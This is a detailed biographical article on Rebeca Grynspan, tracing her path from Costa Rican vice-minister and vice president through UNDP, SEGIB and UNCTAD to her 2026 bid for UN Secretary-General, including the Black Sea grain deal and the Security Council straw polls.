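# Rebeca Grynspan: from Costa Rican economist to head of UNCTAD

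## Economist, minister and vice president in Costa Rica, to 1998

Rebeca Grynspan Mayufis, born in San José on 14 December 1955, is a Costa Rican economist and former vice president of her country who became head of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, in September 2021. As of December 2026, she is on leave from that post and running to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General. She is ahead in the Security Council's informal votes on the candidates, but after ten rounds the Council has not yet recommended anyone, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general as Dec. 31 deadline* (2026).

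Grynspan made her career in Costa Rica before holding senior posts in four international organisations, all after 2000. The United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), based in Geneva, studies trade, finance and investment from the standpoint of developing countries; since April 2024 it has used the public name UN Trade and Development. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs development projects in member countries. The Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC) is the UN's research and advisory body for that region. The Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB), in Madrid, serves a conference of 22 countries: Spain, Portugal, Andorra and the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking states of Latin America.

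Her parents were Polish Jews who left Poland and started again in Costa Rica, and she cites their story when she argues publicly for the UN. "I am the daughter of this peace," she told member states at her hearing as a candidate (United Nations, *Interactive dialogue with Ms. Rebeca Grynspan Mayufis*, 2026). She used nearly the same phrase in La Nación's interview *Rebeca Grynspan* and credited the UN with making the peace after the Second World War possible.

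### Training and university work

Grynspan earned a bachelor's degree in economics at the University of Costa Rica and a master's in economics at the University of Sussex in England. UNCTAD gives economics as her subject at both. One article, The Tico Times' *Costa Rican tapped for senior U.N. position* (2009), says she studied sociology at Sussex, but this is probably a mix-up. An earlier Tico Times profile, *Tica to Head Regional Development Program*, says she took sociology courses at the University of Costa Rica and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and calls the Sussex degree a master's in economics.

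She began her career at the University of Costa Rica, as a researcher in its economic research institute and, according to Inter-American Dialogue's *Rebeca Grynspan*, a professor in its School of Economics. By the election campaign of 1985 she was an adviser in the presidential office. Her party, the National Liberation Party, held the presidency and would soon win it again.

### The debt crisis and the vice-ministry of finance

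Costa Rica had stopped paying its foreign debt four years earlier. Through the 1970s the government had kept a fixed exchange rate, partly to keep imports cheap for local industry. After the oil shocks, that rate badly overvalued the colón, and when the dollar strengthened, the government could no longer defend it. In 1981 the price of a dollar rose by more than 500 percent, which made the state's dollar debts over six times as expensive in colones. Inflation reached three digits. The country ran out of reserves, foreign lenders cut it off, and it suspended payments of interest and principal.

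The crisis strained the budget because a state in that position collects its taxes in one currency and owes its debts in another. The economist Gonzalez-Vega (1988), in *Debt, Stabilization, and Liberalization in Costa Rica*, treated the stabilisation and liberalisation that followed as responses to a fiscal crisis. President Luis Alberto Monge, who took office in 1982, restored relations with the international lenders. His successor, Óscar Arias, inherited a deficit that the lenders wanted reduced and creditors who were still waiting for terms.

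In a later speech at UNCTAD, Grynspan said that Latin America had needed two decades to regain the social indicators it had before the debt distress of the 1980s. She worked in Costa Rica's finance ministry for part of that period, as vice-minister under Fernando Naranjo from 1986 to 1988. UNCTAD's official biography, *Rebeca Grynspan* (2023), gives her title as "Deputy Finance Minister", but some profiles overstate the post and call her a former finance minister. Inter-American Dialogue's profile wrongly lists the vice-ministry as concurrent with her vice presidency, which began six years after she had left the ministry.

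Grynspan's short memoir, *Mi caso de supermujer*, gives the fullest account of the job. She recalls that Arias and Naranjo telephoned soon after the election to offer her the post. She had a three-year-old daughter and a newborn son and said it was impossible. They called back and proposed that the sitting vice-minister stay on while Grynspan was breastfeeding, and that she work half-time during that period. In practice she worked twelve hours a day. She formally took up the post after about six months.

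She was responsible for the budget, which meant dealing with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF lends to governments that cannot meet their foreign payments and attaches conditions, usually including a ceiling on public spending or borrowing. Grynspan negotiated the spending limits in Costa Rica's agreements with the Fund. She also sat in on wage rounds and talks with the unions, because almost every dispute in government was ultimately about the budget. When an IMF team was in San José, work continued without a break until the team left, and her daughter sometimes sat on her lap during the sessions. The ministry seems to have had two vice-ministers at the time, since *Origen y caracter de la crisis actual*, by the economist Guillermo Zúñiga, lists him as vice-minister of finance for 1986–1990.

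This bears on her later claim that she negotiated her country's debt. Costa Rica was bargaining with several sets of creditors, and the talks were linked. According to a United Nations survey of the Costa Rican economy in 1987, negotiations with the private banks and with the Paris Club, the group of creditor governments that reschedules official loans, stalled that year while other talks went on. Both kinds of creditor generally wanted an IMF programme in place before they would offer relief. The spending limits, on which she was a principal negotiator, were therefore part of the route to a debt settlement. Her memoir does not mention bargaining over the repayment terms themselves. The large settlement with the commercial banks, in which Costa Rica bought back much of its debt at a steep discount, came in 1989–90, after she had left the ministry. It would be safer to say that she negotiated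 with the IMF during the debt crisis.

The talks had harmful effects at home. Consumer price inflation rose from 12 to almost 17 percent in 1987, and the same survey attributed much of the increase to the removal of subsidies on basic goods and heavy money creation the year before. Critics of adjustment in Costa Rica also argued that, over the 1980s, the officials who negotiated for the country came to share the lenders' outlook and began to present as national necessity what they had earlier seen as outside pressure. Grynspan held one of the posts these critics had in mind. In her memoir she gives no opinion on the policies she was negotiating, so it neither supports nor answers the charge.

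She resigned after two years. Her son had cut his forehead in a fall while she was in a Sunday meeting with the Fund, and she decided she could not go on like that. Reporters assumed she had quarrelled with Naranjo and did not believe her when she said she was leaving for her family. In the memoir she calls her earlier confidence "el síndrome de supermujer", the superwoman syndrome, and blames a society that had no arrangements for combining such a job with raising small children. She expected never to get a comparable chance again, and went back to advising in the presidential office until Arias's term ended in 1990.

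### Second vice president under Figueres

José María Figueres won the presidency in 1994 with Grynspan on his ticket. Costa Ricans elect a president and two vice presidents together for four years. Under the constitution, the vice presidents replace a president who dies or leaves office, in the order in which they stood on the ticket, and the president may call on either to stand in during a temporary absence. The office carries little other power, but vice presidents may also hold ministries, so their influence depends on what the president assigns them. Figueres gave Grynspan a good deal of responsibility. She coordinated the social sector for the whole term and the economic sector in 1995–96, and was housing minister from 1996 to 1998.

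Autonomous institutions, each with its own board and budget, carry out much of Costa Rica's social policy. They include the social security fund, which provides health care and pensions, and the welfare institute, which pays benefits to poor families. A coordinating minister can set priorities and press these institutions to focus on the same places and households, but has few ways to compel them.

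The main vehicle for this was the National Plan to Combat Poverty, which grouped existing and new programmes under five headings: children, women, employment, support for vulnerable groups, and local development. The plan is hard to call a success judging by the poverty rate. In the national household survey, about a fifth of households were poor in 1994, between 21 and 22 percent in 1996, and about a fifth again in 1998. The big fall, from nearly a third of households in 1991, came before the plan existed. The economy stalled in 1996, so the plan may have given households some protection, but the survey figures alone cannot separate its effect from that of the slump.

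The slump followed a fiscal squeeze and fell within her years as economic coordinator. In September 1994 the government had closed the Banco Anglo Costarricense, a state bank, after heavy losses that public funds had to cover. Figueres lacked a legislative majority, and in 1995 he made a pact with the opposition leader and former president Rafael Ángel Calderón to pass a set of economic laws. One raised the sales tax from 10 to 15 percent for eighteen months, after which it was to fall to 13 percent. Another, passed in July 1995, raised contributions and tightened retirement conditions in the separate pension system for teachers, whose benefits the state was largely financing.

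The teachers' unions responded to the pension law with a strike that lasted weeks and very large marches in San José. They objected that the government was making its own employees pay for a deficit they had not caused, and that two party leaders had settled the matter between them. The government argued that a pension scheme for one profession was drawing on taxes paid by people with much smaller pensions or none. The law stood. Inter-American Dialogue credits Grynspan with coordinating pension reform as well as economic adjustment and poverty reduction, so she shares responsibility for the law, though the pact was the president's. Because she held both the social and economic briefs, she was also answering for the poverty plan while helping to run the austerity that critics opposed.

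Grynspan told The Tico Times some years later that economic and social development are "two faces of the same coin", adding that the economic part comes first. She also cited Costa Rica as a country whose living standards were well above what its income would predict, because it directed its resources to its citizens.

Her last portfolio, housing, had more money. Costa Rica's housing policy was based on the family housing bonus, a one-off state grant that helps low-income households buy, build or repair a home. A 1986 law, from the first year of the Arias government, created the grant and a state Mortgage and Housing Bank to finance it. The bank passes the money to approved lenders, which assess families' applications and may add a loan to the grant. The law assigned the scheme at least 33 percent of the national family allowances fund, which draws mainly on a payroll tax, and 3 percent of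 the ordinary national budget.

Grynspan also chaired the bank's board, according to Inter-American Dialogue, which gives no dates for it. If the two posts overlapped, she was in charge of both housing policy and the institution that paid for it, which gave her much more direct authority than she had as a coordinator. The scheme's weak point was its income. Payroll revenue falls in a slump, and a finance ministry short of cash had an incentive to delay the transfers that the law required it to make to the fund. As a former budget vice-minister, she knew that problem from the ministry's side.

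The Figueres government left office in May 1998. Grynspan worked as a consultant for the next three years.

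## Development posts at the UN and the Ibero-American secretariat, 2001–2021

In 2001 Grynspan moved to Mexico City to run ECLAC's office there. For the next twenty years she worked for organisations that could advise governments, run projects with them or bring their ministers together, but could not make laws or set national budgets.

### ECLAC and two UN panels

ECLAC's Mexico office serves Mexico, Central America and part of the Caribbean. Its economists survey the region's economies, advise ministries and estimate the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes. As director, Grynspan was on the staff of the UN Secretariat and could decide what the office studied, though governments were free to ignore its findings.

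She also sat on two UN advisory panels, which the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica as Director* (2005) lists among her qualifications for her next job. One was the High-Level Panel on Financing for Development, led by the former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo, which UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had asked how poor countries could pay for development. The panel reported in June 2001 that reaching the UN's goals for 2015 would take roughly $50 billion a year in extra aid, and proposed an international tax organisation. Governments promised more aid at a conference in Monterrey the following year but did not create the tax body.

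The other panel was the poverty task force of the Millennium Project, a group of experts Annan had asked to plan how to reach the same goals, which covered poverty, schooling and health. The project's 2005 report advised poor countries to calculate the cost of meeting the goals and asked donors to cover what those countries could not afford. Both panels wrote collectively, so it is hard to trace any one proposal to Grynspan.

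### The regional bureau and the second post at UNDP

Annan appointed Grynspan to head UNDP's bureau for Latin America and the Caribbean in December 2005, and she started in March 2006. She now oversaw 24 country offices and a professional staff of 800, a much larger operation than the Mexico office. But UNDP country offices work under programmes agreed with their host governments, which in Latin America put up much of the money. A regional director can therefore supervise the offices and propose priorities, but can do little in a country against its government's wishes.

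Under Grynspan the bureau began its first regional human development report, on inequality, which came out in July 2010, a few months after she left. She also started to work on Haiti. In a 2006 briefing to the Security Council, she asked for the UN peacekeeping mission there and the UN's development agencies to align their work on police reform, the courts and the disarmament of armed groups, according to 1 for 8 Billion's *Policy Profile*, a set of NGO assessments of her record and positions as a candidate.

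In January 2010 Ban Ki-moon, Annan's successor, made Grynspan Associate Administrator of UNDP with the rank of Under-Secretary-General. UN News' *Former Costa Rican vice-president chosen to fill senior UN post* described the job as "second-in-command". Her superior was Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, who had the final say on the organisation's direction. Clark's appointment had needed more steps. Ban consulted UNDP's Executive Board and then asked the General Assembly to confirm her, according to Scoop's *SG Appoints Helen Clark As UNDP Administrator*. Grynspan's formal duty was to help Clark oversee UNDP's programmes, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica as Associate Administrator*.

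Grynspan coordinated UNDP's work in what it called crisis countries, including Somalia, Afghanistan and Sudan. According to 1 for 8 Billion, her tasks also included programme oversight, financial management and relations with member states. She was also involved in the response to Typhoon Haiyan, which hit the Philippines in November 2013. In Manila Bulletin's *Why Rebeca Grynspan is the leader the UN needs now* (2026), a columnist who worked with her then as a junior UN employee praises her as a leader who listened. The column endorses her candidacy, so it is better evidence of how she treated staff than of what the relief effort achieved.

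### The commission for Haiti's reconstruction

The earthquake that struck Haiti on 12 January 2010 killed at least 220,000 people by most estimates, and the Haitian government later put the figure at over 300,000. It killed about 17 percent of the civil service and destroyed all but one of the ministry buildings, leaving the state barely able to function when it was supposed to direct the rebuilding.

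In April 2010 the Haitian government created the Interim Haiti Recovery Commission for eighteen months. The prime minister, Jean-Max Bellerive, and the former US president Bill Clinton co-chaired it. Haitians held at least half the seats on the board, and donors that had pledged at least $100 million over two years, or $200 million in debt relief, could each have one. Donors and charities submitted projects, and the board approved those that fitted the government's reconstruction plan. The commission did not pay for projects or carry them out. A separate trust fund, with money from several donors, financed some of them through the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and the UN.

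The UN had one vote on the commission. Haiti Support Group's *Reconstruction Commission members announced*, an early list, names Clark as the UN's voting member and counts 24 voting members in all. By March 2011 Grynspan was representing the UN, so she seems to have taken over the seat from Clark. Her position was slightly awkward because UNDP was also giving the commission technical assistance, as UNDP's *Rapport descriptif final UNDG/HRF-5* records, and UN agencies could receive money for projects that the board had approved.

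Grynspan described Haiti's reconstruction to the foreign affairs committee of the French parliament on 9 March 2011 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Rebeca Grynspan, administratrice associée du Programme des Nations unies*, 2011). She said the number of people in emergency camps had fallen from 1.5 million to about 810,000, and short-term work schemes run by UNDP and others had employed 500,000 people. Crews had cleared over 2 million of an estimated 10 million cubic metres of rubble. In Léogâne, at the earthquake's epicentre, UNDP had hired local people to clear the rubble and had removed 70 percent of it. UNDP was using the same method in Port-au-Prince.

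She was also fairly blunt about the failures, and told the deputies that no one could rebuild a country project by project. The commission had approved $3 billion of projects but found money for only half. Donors were slow to release what they had promised, partly because they were waiting for a disputed presidential election to be settled. Too much of the effort had gone to the capital. Years of foreign spending on the courts and police had produced very little, partly, she said, because donors had run the work themselves. International organisations were hiring away the most capable Haitian officials with better salaries.

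Some deputies were sceptical. One asked whether anyone was in charge, and Grynspan answered that the prime minister was the real head of the effort. Another put UNDP's running costs at close to 40 percent. Grynspan said she did not know where that figure came from, and put the costs at 7 percent for the Haiti operation and about 13 percent for UNDP as a whole.

Two months later the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, published a more detailed assessment, *Haiti Reconstruction* (2011). It counted 86 approved projects worth $3.2 billion, for which donors had committed $2.1 billion when they were approved. US officials told the auditors that the commission had made donors' plans more transparent and better coordinated, citing a French–American agreement to rebuild the general hospital in Port-au-Prince. But 22 of the commission's 34 priority posts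 were still vacant in January 2011. The board had also approved several times as much money for agriculture as for clearing debris, although the government had estimated that the two needed nearly the same amount.

The office meant to guard against corruption was even later. Grynspan had told the French deputies that she hoped it would be working within four weeks. According to GAO, its director started in late March, with no other staff.

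The sharpest criticism came from the commission's own Haitian members. In December 2010 they wrote to the two chairmen that they felt "completely disconnected" from its work (unofficial translation in The Real News Network, 2010). They received project papers the day before meetings, did not know the consultants' names, and believed their only role was to endorse decisions by the executive committee and the director. One of them, Jean-Marie Bourjolly, had warned that the board was approving a collection of mismatched projects that would not add up to a recovery. Grynspan took up part of this complaint in Paris. She asked for the Haitian members to have a bigger role, and pointed out that the foreign representatives came with staff, telephones and meeting rooms while the Haitians had none of these.

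The commission never recovered its standing, and its mandate ran out on 21 October 2011. President Michel Martelly and his prime minister wanted another year, but parliament refused to debate an extension until it had answers about the commission's staff, methods and results, according to Latin America Bureau's *Deconstructing the IHRC's Reconstruction*. GAO later noted that the planning ministry took over many of the commission's tasks. CEPR (2011), a Washington think tank critical of the international effort, calculated that the agencies using the trust fund had spent 15 percent of their $267 million by the end of September 2011.

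Holding one member of a large board responsible for this would be unfair, particularly as the commission could not make donors pay. But she represented one of the main institutions in the reconstruction for at least part of the commission's term, and the weaknesses she described in Paris remained when the commission closed.

At an event on 28 October 2026, Grynspan said that the UN "has failed Haiti", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Rebeca Grynspan Would Lead the United Nations*. She added that the Security Council was now trying a new model there. She was speaking of the UN as a whole, whose failures in Haiti went well beyond the commission. In 2016 Ban apologised for the UN's role in the cholera epidemic that began in October 2010, which investigators had linked to a peacekeepers' camp. Grynspan's remark is consistent with what she told the French deputies in 2011, although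 she also listed successes on UNDP's behalf then.

### Leading SEGIB by consensus

Grynspan left UNDP in 2014 to lead an international organisation for the first time. On 24 February, at a special meeting in Mexico City, the foreign ministers of the 22 Ibero-American countries elected her unopposed as Secretary-General of the Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB). She took office on 1 April and was the first woman in the post, according to SEGIB's *Former Secretary-General*. The 22 countries renewed her mandate in March 2018, according to the University of Salamanca's *Curriculum vitae breve de Rebeca Grysnpan*.

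SEGIB prepares the summits of the Ibero-American Conference and follows up on the leaders' decisions. It also supports voluntary cooperation programmes in fields such as culture, education and science. The governments decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text, and a proposal has to be acceptable to Cuba and Venezuela as well as to Spain, Colombia and Chile. The Secretary-General has no vote, cannot enforce decisions and depends on the member governments for money, with Spain the largest contributor. The Secretary-General also has to settle most disagreements before the leaders meet, which would be nearly impossible after taking sides in a dispute between members.

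This became harder in her second term. From 2019 many member governments no longer recognised Nicolás Maduro as president of Venezuela, while others still did. The summits continued, and Venezuela took part in the one Andorra hosted in April 2021, which the pandemic had delayed. The leaders there called for fair access to vaccines, which was useful as a common position, but the conference had no vaccines to distribute and no power over the companies that made them.

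The Diplomat (2021) credits Grynspan with leading the renewal of the summits, although leaders had decided in 2013, before she took office, to meet every two years instead of annually. Her task was to make the summits produce results in the time between them. SEGIB's *Ibero-América en marcha* (2014), a bulletin from her first months, promised a more practical organisation with concrete results and closer links to the other Ibero-American bodies.

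Student and researcher exchange was the main test of this. At Grynspan's first summit, in Veracruz in December 2014, the leaders backed an Alliance for Academic Mobility, with a target of 200,000 exchanges by 2020. SEGIB could not create the places itself, so it had to persuade governments, universities and companies to pay for them. Foreign ministers reviewed progress in Cartagena a year later, too early to tell whether the target would be met. They also reviewed a new Ibero-American television channel and the reorganisation of SEGIB's offices in Mexico City, Lima and Montevideo. According to the Government of Mexico, its foreign minister, Claudia Ruiz Massieu, acknowledged Grynspan's work on these decisions, though Mexico had hosted the Veracruz summit and had an interest in its success.

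Grynspan also used the post to work on women's economic rights. With UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, SEGIB compared the region's laws restricting women's work or control of property. The comparison gave campaigners and ministers a list of laws to target, though only national parliaments could repeal them.

When her mandate ended on 10 September 2021, Grynspan said that the members' support had strengthened the conference as a space for "political dialogue, meeting and cooperation", according to the English version of her message published in The Diplomat.

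### Technology and jobs

While at SEGIB, Grynspan joined the Global Commission on the Future of Work, which the International Labour Organization (ILO) set up in 2017. The ILO is the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. Cyril Ramaphosa, president of South Africa, and Stefan Löfven, prime minister of Sweden, were the commission's co-chairs when it finished its work. Its report, *Work for a Brighter Future*, was published in January 2019 and sets out the position on technology and employment that Grynspan endorsed before she joined UNCTAD.

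The commissioners expected AI, automation and robotics to create jobs as well as destroy them, but worried that the people who lost their jobs might be the least able to take the new ones. They therefore proposed a universal entitlement to lifelong learning, so that workers could retrain throughout their careers, and more support for people changing jobs.

The commissioners were more specific about algorithms at work, where software was already assigning tasks, rating performance and tracking employees through sensors and wearable devices. They wanted governments to regulate this kind of management, and called for a "human-in-command" approach to AI, in which people take the final decisions that affect work. For example, an employer could use software to list workers to dismiss, but a person would have to make the decision.

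The commissioners also wanted employers to tell workers about any monitoring. They called for workers to have access to the data held on them, and for limits on collecting information that could lead to discrimination, such as union membership. For platforms that hand out work through an app, often across borders, they proposed an international system of minimum rights, modelled partly on the ILO's convention for seafarers.

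None of this was binding. In June 2019 the ILO's member states adopted a centenary declaration that addressed the protection of workers' personal data and the challenges of platform work but left out the human-in-command rule.

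## Leading UNCTAD and running for UN Secretary-General, 2021–2026

At UNCTAD, Grynspan again led an organisation that could not bind governments. The General Assembly set it up in 1964, under pressure from developing countries that thought the trading system worked against them. Members discuss trade and finance at UNCTAD but negotiate enforceable trade rules at the World Trade Organization. UNCTAD's staff do research, bring governments together and give technical help. *Global Trade Update (December 2026)* (2026), which is typical of the research, forecasts about $41 trillion in world trade for 2026. The technical help is more tangible, with around 100 countries and territories using UNCTAD's customs software and about 60 using its program for recording public debt.

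The UN Secretary-General appoints the head of UNCTAD and the General Assembly confirms the choice, under the founding resolution cited in the United Nations' *Confirmation of the appointment of the Secretary-General*. António Guterres consulted the chairs of the regional groups of member states before he proposed Grynspan, according to Raja (2021) in *United Nations*. The Assembly confirmed her on 11 June 2021.

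The UN General Assembly's *Confirmation of the appointment of the Secretary-General* (2021) gives the start of her four-year term as Sunday 12 September 2021, while UNCTAD dates it to the following day. She was the first woman appointed to the post, although Isabelle Durant of Belgium had been acting head for the previous seven months. The term was due to end in September 2025, but UNCTAD still lists her as Secretary-General in December 2026, so she evidently received an extension.

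The head of UNCTAD decides much of what its economists study and can speak publicly about their findings. Member governments set the broad mandate at a conference every four years and supervise the organisation between conferences through meetings such as those of the Trade and Development Board (UNCTAD, *Trade and Development Board, 73rd session*, 2026). The General Assembly controls the core budget.

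### The Black Sea Grain Initiative

Russia invaded Ukraine five months after Grynspan took office. Ukraine had exported most of its grain through its Black Sea ports, but Russian warships now controlled the approaches, Ukraine had mined its coastal waters against a landing, and merchant ships could not get affordable insurance. By early summer more than 20 million tonnes of grain was stuck in Ukraine with a new harvest on the way. Trains, lorries and Danube barges could carry only part of it.

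In March 2022 Guterres created a crisis group to help countries cope with the war's effects on food, energy and finance. Grynspan coordinated its task team, according to ECLAC's biography of her. In late April Guterres took a proposal to Moscow and Kyiv, then split the negotiations. Martin Griffiths, the UN's humanitarian chief, worked on getting Ukrainian grain out by sea, while Grynspan worked on exports of Russian food and fertiliser.

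Moscow wanted the second set of talks in return for the first. Western sanctions did not ban trade in Russian food and largely spared fertiliser, but banks, insurers and shipping companies were wary of any business with Russia. Grynspan discussed the obstacles with officials in Moscow, Washington and Brussels. She could not lift sanctions, but she could seek written assurance that companies would not get into trouble for handling these cargoes. In July the US Treasury and the European Union both clarified their rules.

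The parties signed two agreements in Istanbul on 22 July 2022:

- The Black Sea Grain Initiative opened a shipping corridor to three Ukrainian ports, Odesa, Chornomorsk and Pivdennyi, for a renewable period of 120 days. Russia and Ukraine refused to sign the same document, so each signed its own copy with Türkiye and the UN.
- A three-year memorandum between Russia and the UN committed UN officials to work on removing obstacles to Russian food and fertiliser exports.

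Under the Initiative, an empty ship stopped near Istanbul, where Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN inspectors checked it for weapons. It sailed along the corridor, loaded, and came back for a second inspection before going on to its destination. The first ship left Odesa on 1 August.

Over the next year more than 1,000 voyages carried almost 33 million tonnes of grain and other food. China was the largest buyer, and only about 3 percent went to low-income countries. Russia cited this as proof that the arrangement did not serve the poor. The UN replied that extra supply lowers the price for every importer, including those that buy their grain elsewhere.

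Russia suspended its participation for a few days in autumn 2022, after a drone attack on its fleet at Sevastopol. From March 2023 it would agree only to 60-day extensions, and inspections slowed. Most of its complaints concerned Grynspan's side of the package. It wanted its state agricultural bank reconnected to SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, and it wanted to resume pumping ammonia, a raw material for fertiliser, through a pipeline across Ukraine. The UN could not deliver either, because the EU had imposed the SWIFT ban and the pipeline ran through a war zone. Russia let the Initiative lapse on 17 July 2023, and the memorandum expired two years later.

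Building Bridges, a Geneva conference on sustainable finance, describes Grynspan in its speaker biography as one of the deal's principal brokers. That is fair if the deal means the whole package, but Griffiths and the Turkish government had more to do with the corridor itself. Her part of the work had some practical results, such as the donation to Malawi of Russian fertiliser that had been stuck in European ports. Russia also exported a record amount of wheat in the 2022–23 season, which makes it hard to believe sanctions were holding back its grain as badly as it claimed. It is much less clear how far UN diplomacy contributed to that record, since Russia had a huge harvest and was selling cheaply.

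### Did the agreement cut food prices by 23 percent?

Grynspan has said that food prices fell by 23 percent after the grain agreement. The food price index of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which tracks world prices of cereals, vegetable oils, meat, dairy products and sugar, shows a fall of that size only when measured from its record high in March 2022, four months before the agreement was signed.

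The index fell 23 to 24 percent, from about 160 in March 2022 to about 122 in June 2023, the last full month of the Initiative. It was down to 154 by June 2022 and averaged 141 in July, when the parties signed, so about half of the fall came before the first ship sailed. From July 2022 to June 2023 it fell 13 percent.

Traders may have marked prices down in July because they expected a deal, so the Initiative could still account for some of the early fall. But prices were also falling because Indonesia had lifted a ban on palm oil exports in May, harvests were coming in across the northern hemisphere, and fear of a recession was lowering commodity prices generally. Vegetable oil prices fell particularly steeply.

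The best evidence that the corridor affected prices is that wheat prices jumped when Russia suspended its participation in 2022 and again after it withdrew in July 2023. Neither rise lasted. The FAO index rose slightly in July 2023 and fell again in August, and Ukraine later built up its own shipping route along the western coast of the Black Sea. The Initiative probably made food cheaper than it would otherwise have been, but 23 percent is the total fall from the peak, not an estimate of the Initiative's effect.

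### Managing UNCTAD

Grynspan's most visible change at UNCTAD was a new public name, introduced for the organisation's sixtieth anniversary in 2024 and meant to be easier to understand than an acronym. The legal name and mandate stayed the same.

Money was a bigger problem, because some governments, above all the United States, were paying the UN late or not at all. For 2026 Guterres proposed cutting the UN's regular budget by about 15 percent and its posts by nearly a fifth, and UNCTAD had to find savings along with the rest of the Secretariat. Grynspan did not set the size of the cuts, and could mainly decide which posts and publications to give up. To her credit, UNCTAD's senior posts reached gender parity under her, although the group is so small that a few appointments can change the ratio.

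Grynspan had led UNCTAD for less than a month when Barbados hosted its 2021 conference, held mostly online. She had arrived too late to shape much of the negotiation over the Bridgetown Covenant, which governments adopted there. The covenant called for developing countries to diversify their exports and for better development finance, and it kept debt among UNCTAD's subjects. It did not create the procedure that UNCTAD's economists had long advocated for restructuring the debts of countries that cannot pay.

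The 2025 conference, in Geneva, is a better test of her leadership. It had the highest participation by member states of any UNCTAD conference, according to IT-Online, and more than 40 high-level sessions. Grynspan called it a "conference of renewal". At the closing session on 23 October (UNCTAD, 2025), governments adopted the Geneva Consensus, which sets UNCTAD's programme for the next four years. Getting so many governments to agree on one text was an achievement in a year when the United States was raising tariffs on nearly all of them.

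The practical results were modest. Delegates discussed the Global System of Trade Preferences, under which developing countries lower tariffs for one another, but the conference had no power to reverse any country's tariffs. The Sevilla Forum was launched there so that borrowers, lenders and experts could discuss how to prevent and handle debt crises. The forum has no authority over creditors, so a government in default still has to negotiate separately with the Paris Club, China, bondholders and other lenders, much as Costa Rica did in the 1980s.

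### The candidacy

President Rodrigo Chaves of Costa Rica announced on 8 October 2025 that his country would put Grynspan forward for UN Secretary-General. She was a declared candidate when she presided over the Geneva conference two weeks later. Costa Rica formally nominated her on 3 March 2026.

In a resolution, the General Assembly had asked candidates who held UN posts to consider suspending their work during the campaign, to avoid conflicts of interest. Grynspan suspended hers. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, stayed in his job, arguing that the Assembly had only asked him to "consider" suspending his work, according to PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026).

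Accounts differ on when her leave started. Her Spanish deputy, Pedro Manuel Moreno, became acting head on 1 April 2026, initially until 30 September, according to UNCTAD's *Mr. Pedro Manuel Moreno*. He was still acting head in early December. Grynspan still appeared at UNCTAD's World Investment Forum in Doha, where a photograph in Al-Monitor's *Grynspan leads latest straw poll for UN chief* (2026) shows her speaking at the opening on 25 October.

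Besides AI and digital policy, her programme focuses on mediation and UN reform. A UN Secretary-General can offer to mediate without waiting for instructions, and can bring a threat to peace before the Security Council under Article 99 of the UN Charter. The grain agreement is the obvious precedent in Grynspan's career. It shows that she can work with a permanent member of the Council during a war, but also that the UN can do little if that member decides to leave.

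Reform would depend even more on other people. The UN Secretary-General runs the Secretariat and proposes its budget, but the General Assembly approves the budget, and agencies such as the World Health Organization have their own governing bodies. Only member states can change the Security Council. Grynspan has more administrative experience than most candidates, having overseen programmes at UNDP and run UNCTAD through a period of cuts.

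### Ten straw polls

The Security Council recommends one candidate to the General Assembly, which appoints the Secretary-General. A recommendation needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Before voting formally, the Council holds straw polls, in which each member marks every candidate "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed", according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). The ballots are secret. The Council does not publish the totals, but diplomats leak them within hours.

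The post of secretary-general customarily rotates among regions, and many governments think it is Latin America's turn. There is also pressure to choose a woman, because every secretary-general so far has been a man. Grynspan meets both expectations, as does Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana's ambassador to the UN.

In the first five polls all the ballots looked the same. On 16 October the Council gave its permanent members red ballots, which reveal how many of them oppose a candidate but not which ones. It went back to plain ballots for two polls as new candidates entered, and used red ones again on 20 and 30 November. The leaked results for Grynspan were:

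| Poll (2026) | Encourage | Discourage | No opinion | Permanent members discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 10 | 1 | 4 | Unknown |
| 21 August | 7 | 4 | 4 | Unknown |
| 18 September | 9 | 5 | 1 | Unknown |
| 29 September | 10 | 3 | 2 | Unknown |
| 7 October | 9 | 6 | 0 | Unknown |
| 16 October | 9 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 October | 11 | 4 | 0 | Unknown |
| 5 November | 12 | 3 | 0 | Unknown |
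| 20 November | 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 November | 11 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

She has led every poll except the second, when Rodrigues-Birkett came first (Massoud, 2026, *Security Council holds second secret straw poll for next UN chief*). Her recent gains came entirely from elected members. Six of the ten encouraged her on 16 October, seven on 20 November and eight on 30 November. Three permanent members supported her and two opposed her each time.

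After the October poll, Grynspan argued that it was wrong to speak of vetoes ("No se puede hablar de vetos"), according to La Nación's *Rebeca Grynspan tras sexta votación en el Consejo de Seguridad* (2026). She was right about the procedure, because only a formal vote can produce a veto. A government may also discourage a candidate early on to gain leverage or keep the field open. Six weeks later her argument was harder to sustain, because she still had to win over two permanent members, and a vote against her by either one would be enough to stop her.

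Grynspan's closest rival is now Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates who entered the race in October. In the tenth poll, Grynspan was the only candidate with the necessary nine votes to encourage. Nusseibeh had eight, but the number of permanent members discouraging her had fallen from three to one since the ninth poll, so she has fewer potential vetoes to remove.

Nobody outside the Security Council knows for certain which two permanent members oppose Grynspan. A group of Republican lawmakers has urged the Trump administration to veto her because of what they describe as her pro-abortion views, according to AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Their letter does not show how the United States voted. A UN Secretary-General cannot control national abortion laws but does influence the UN's work on reproductive health, which is presumably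 why the lawmakers care.

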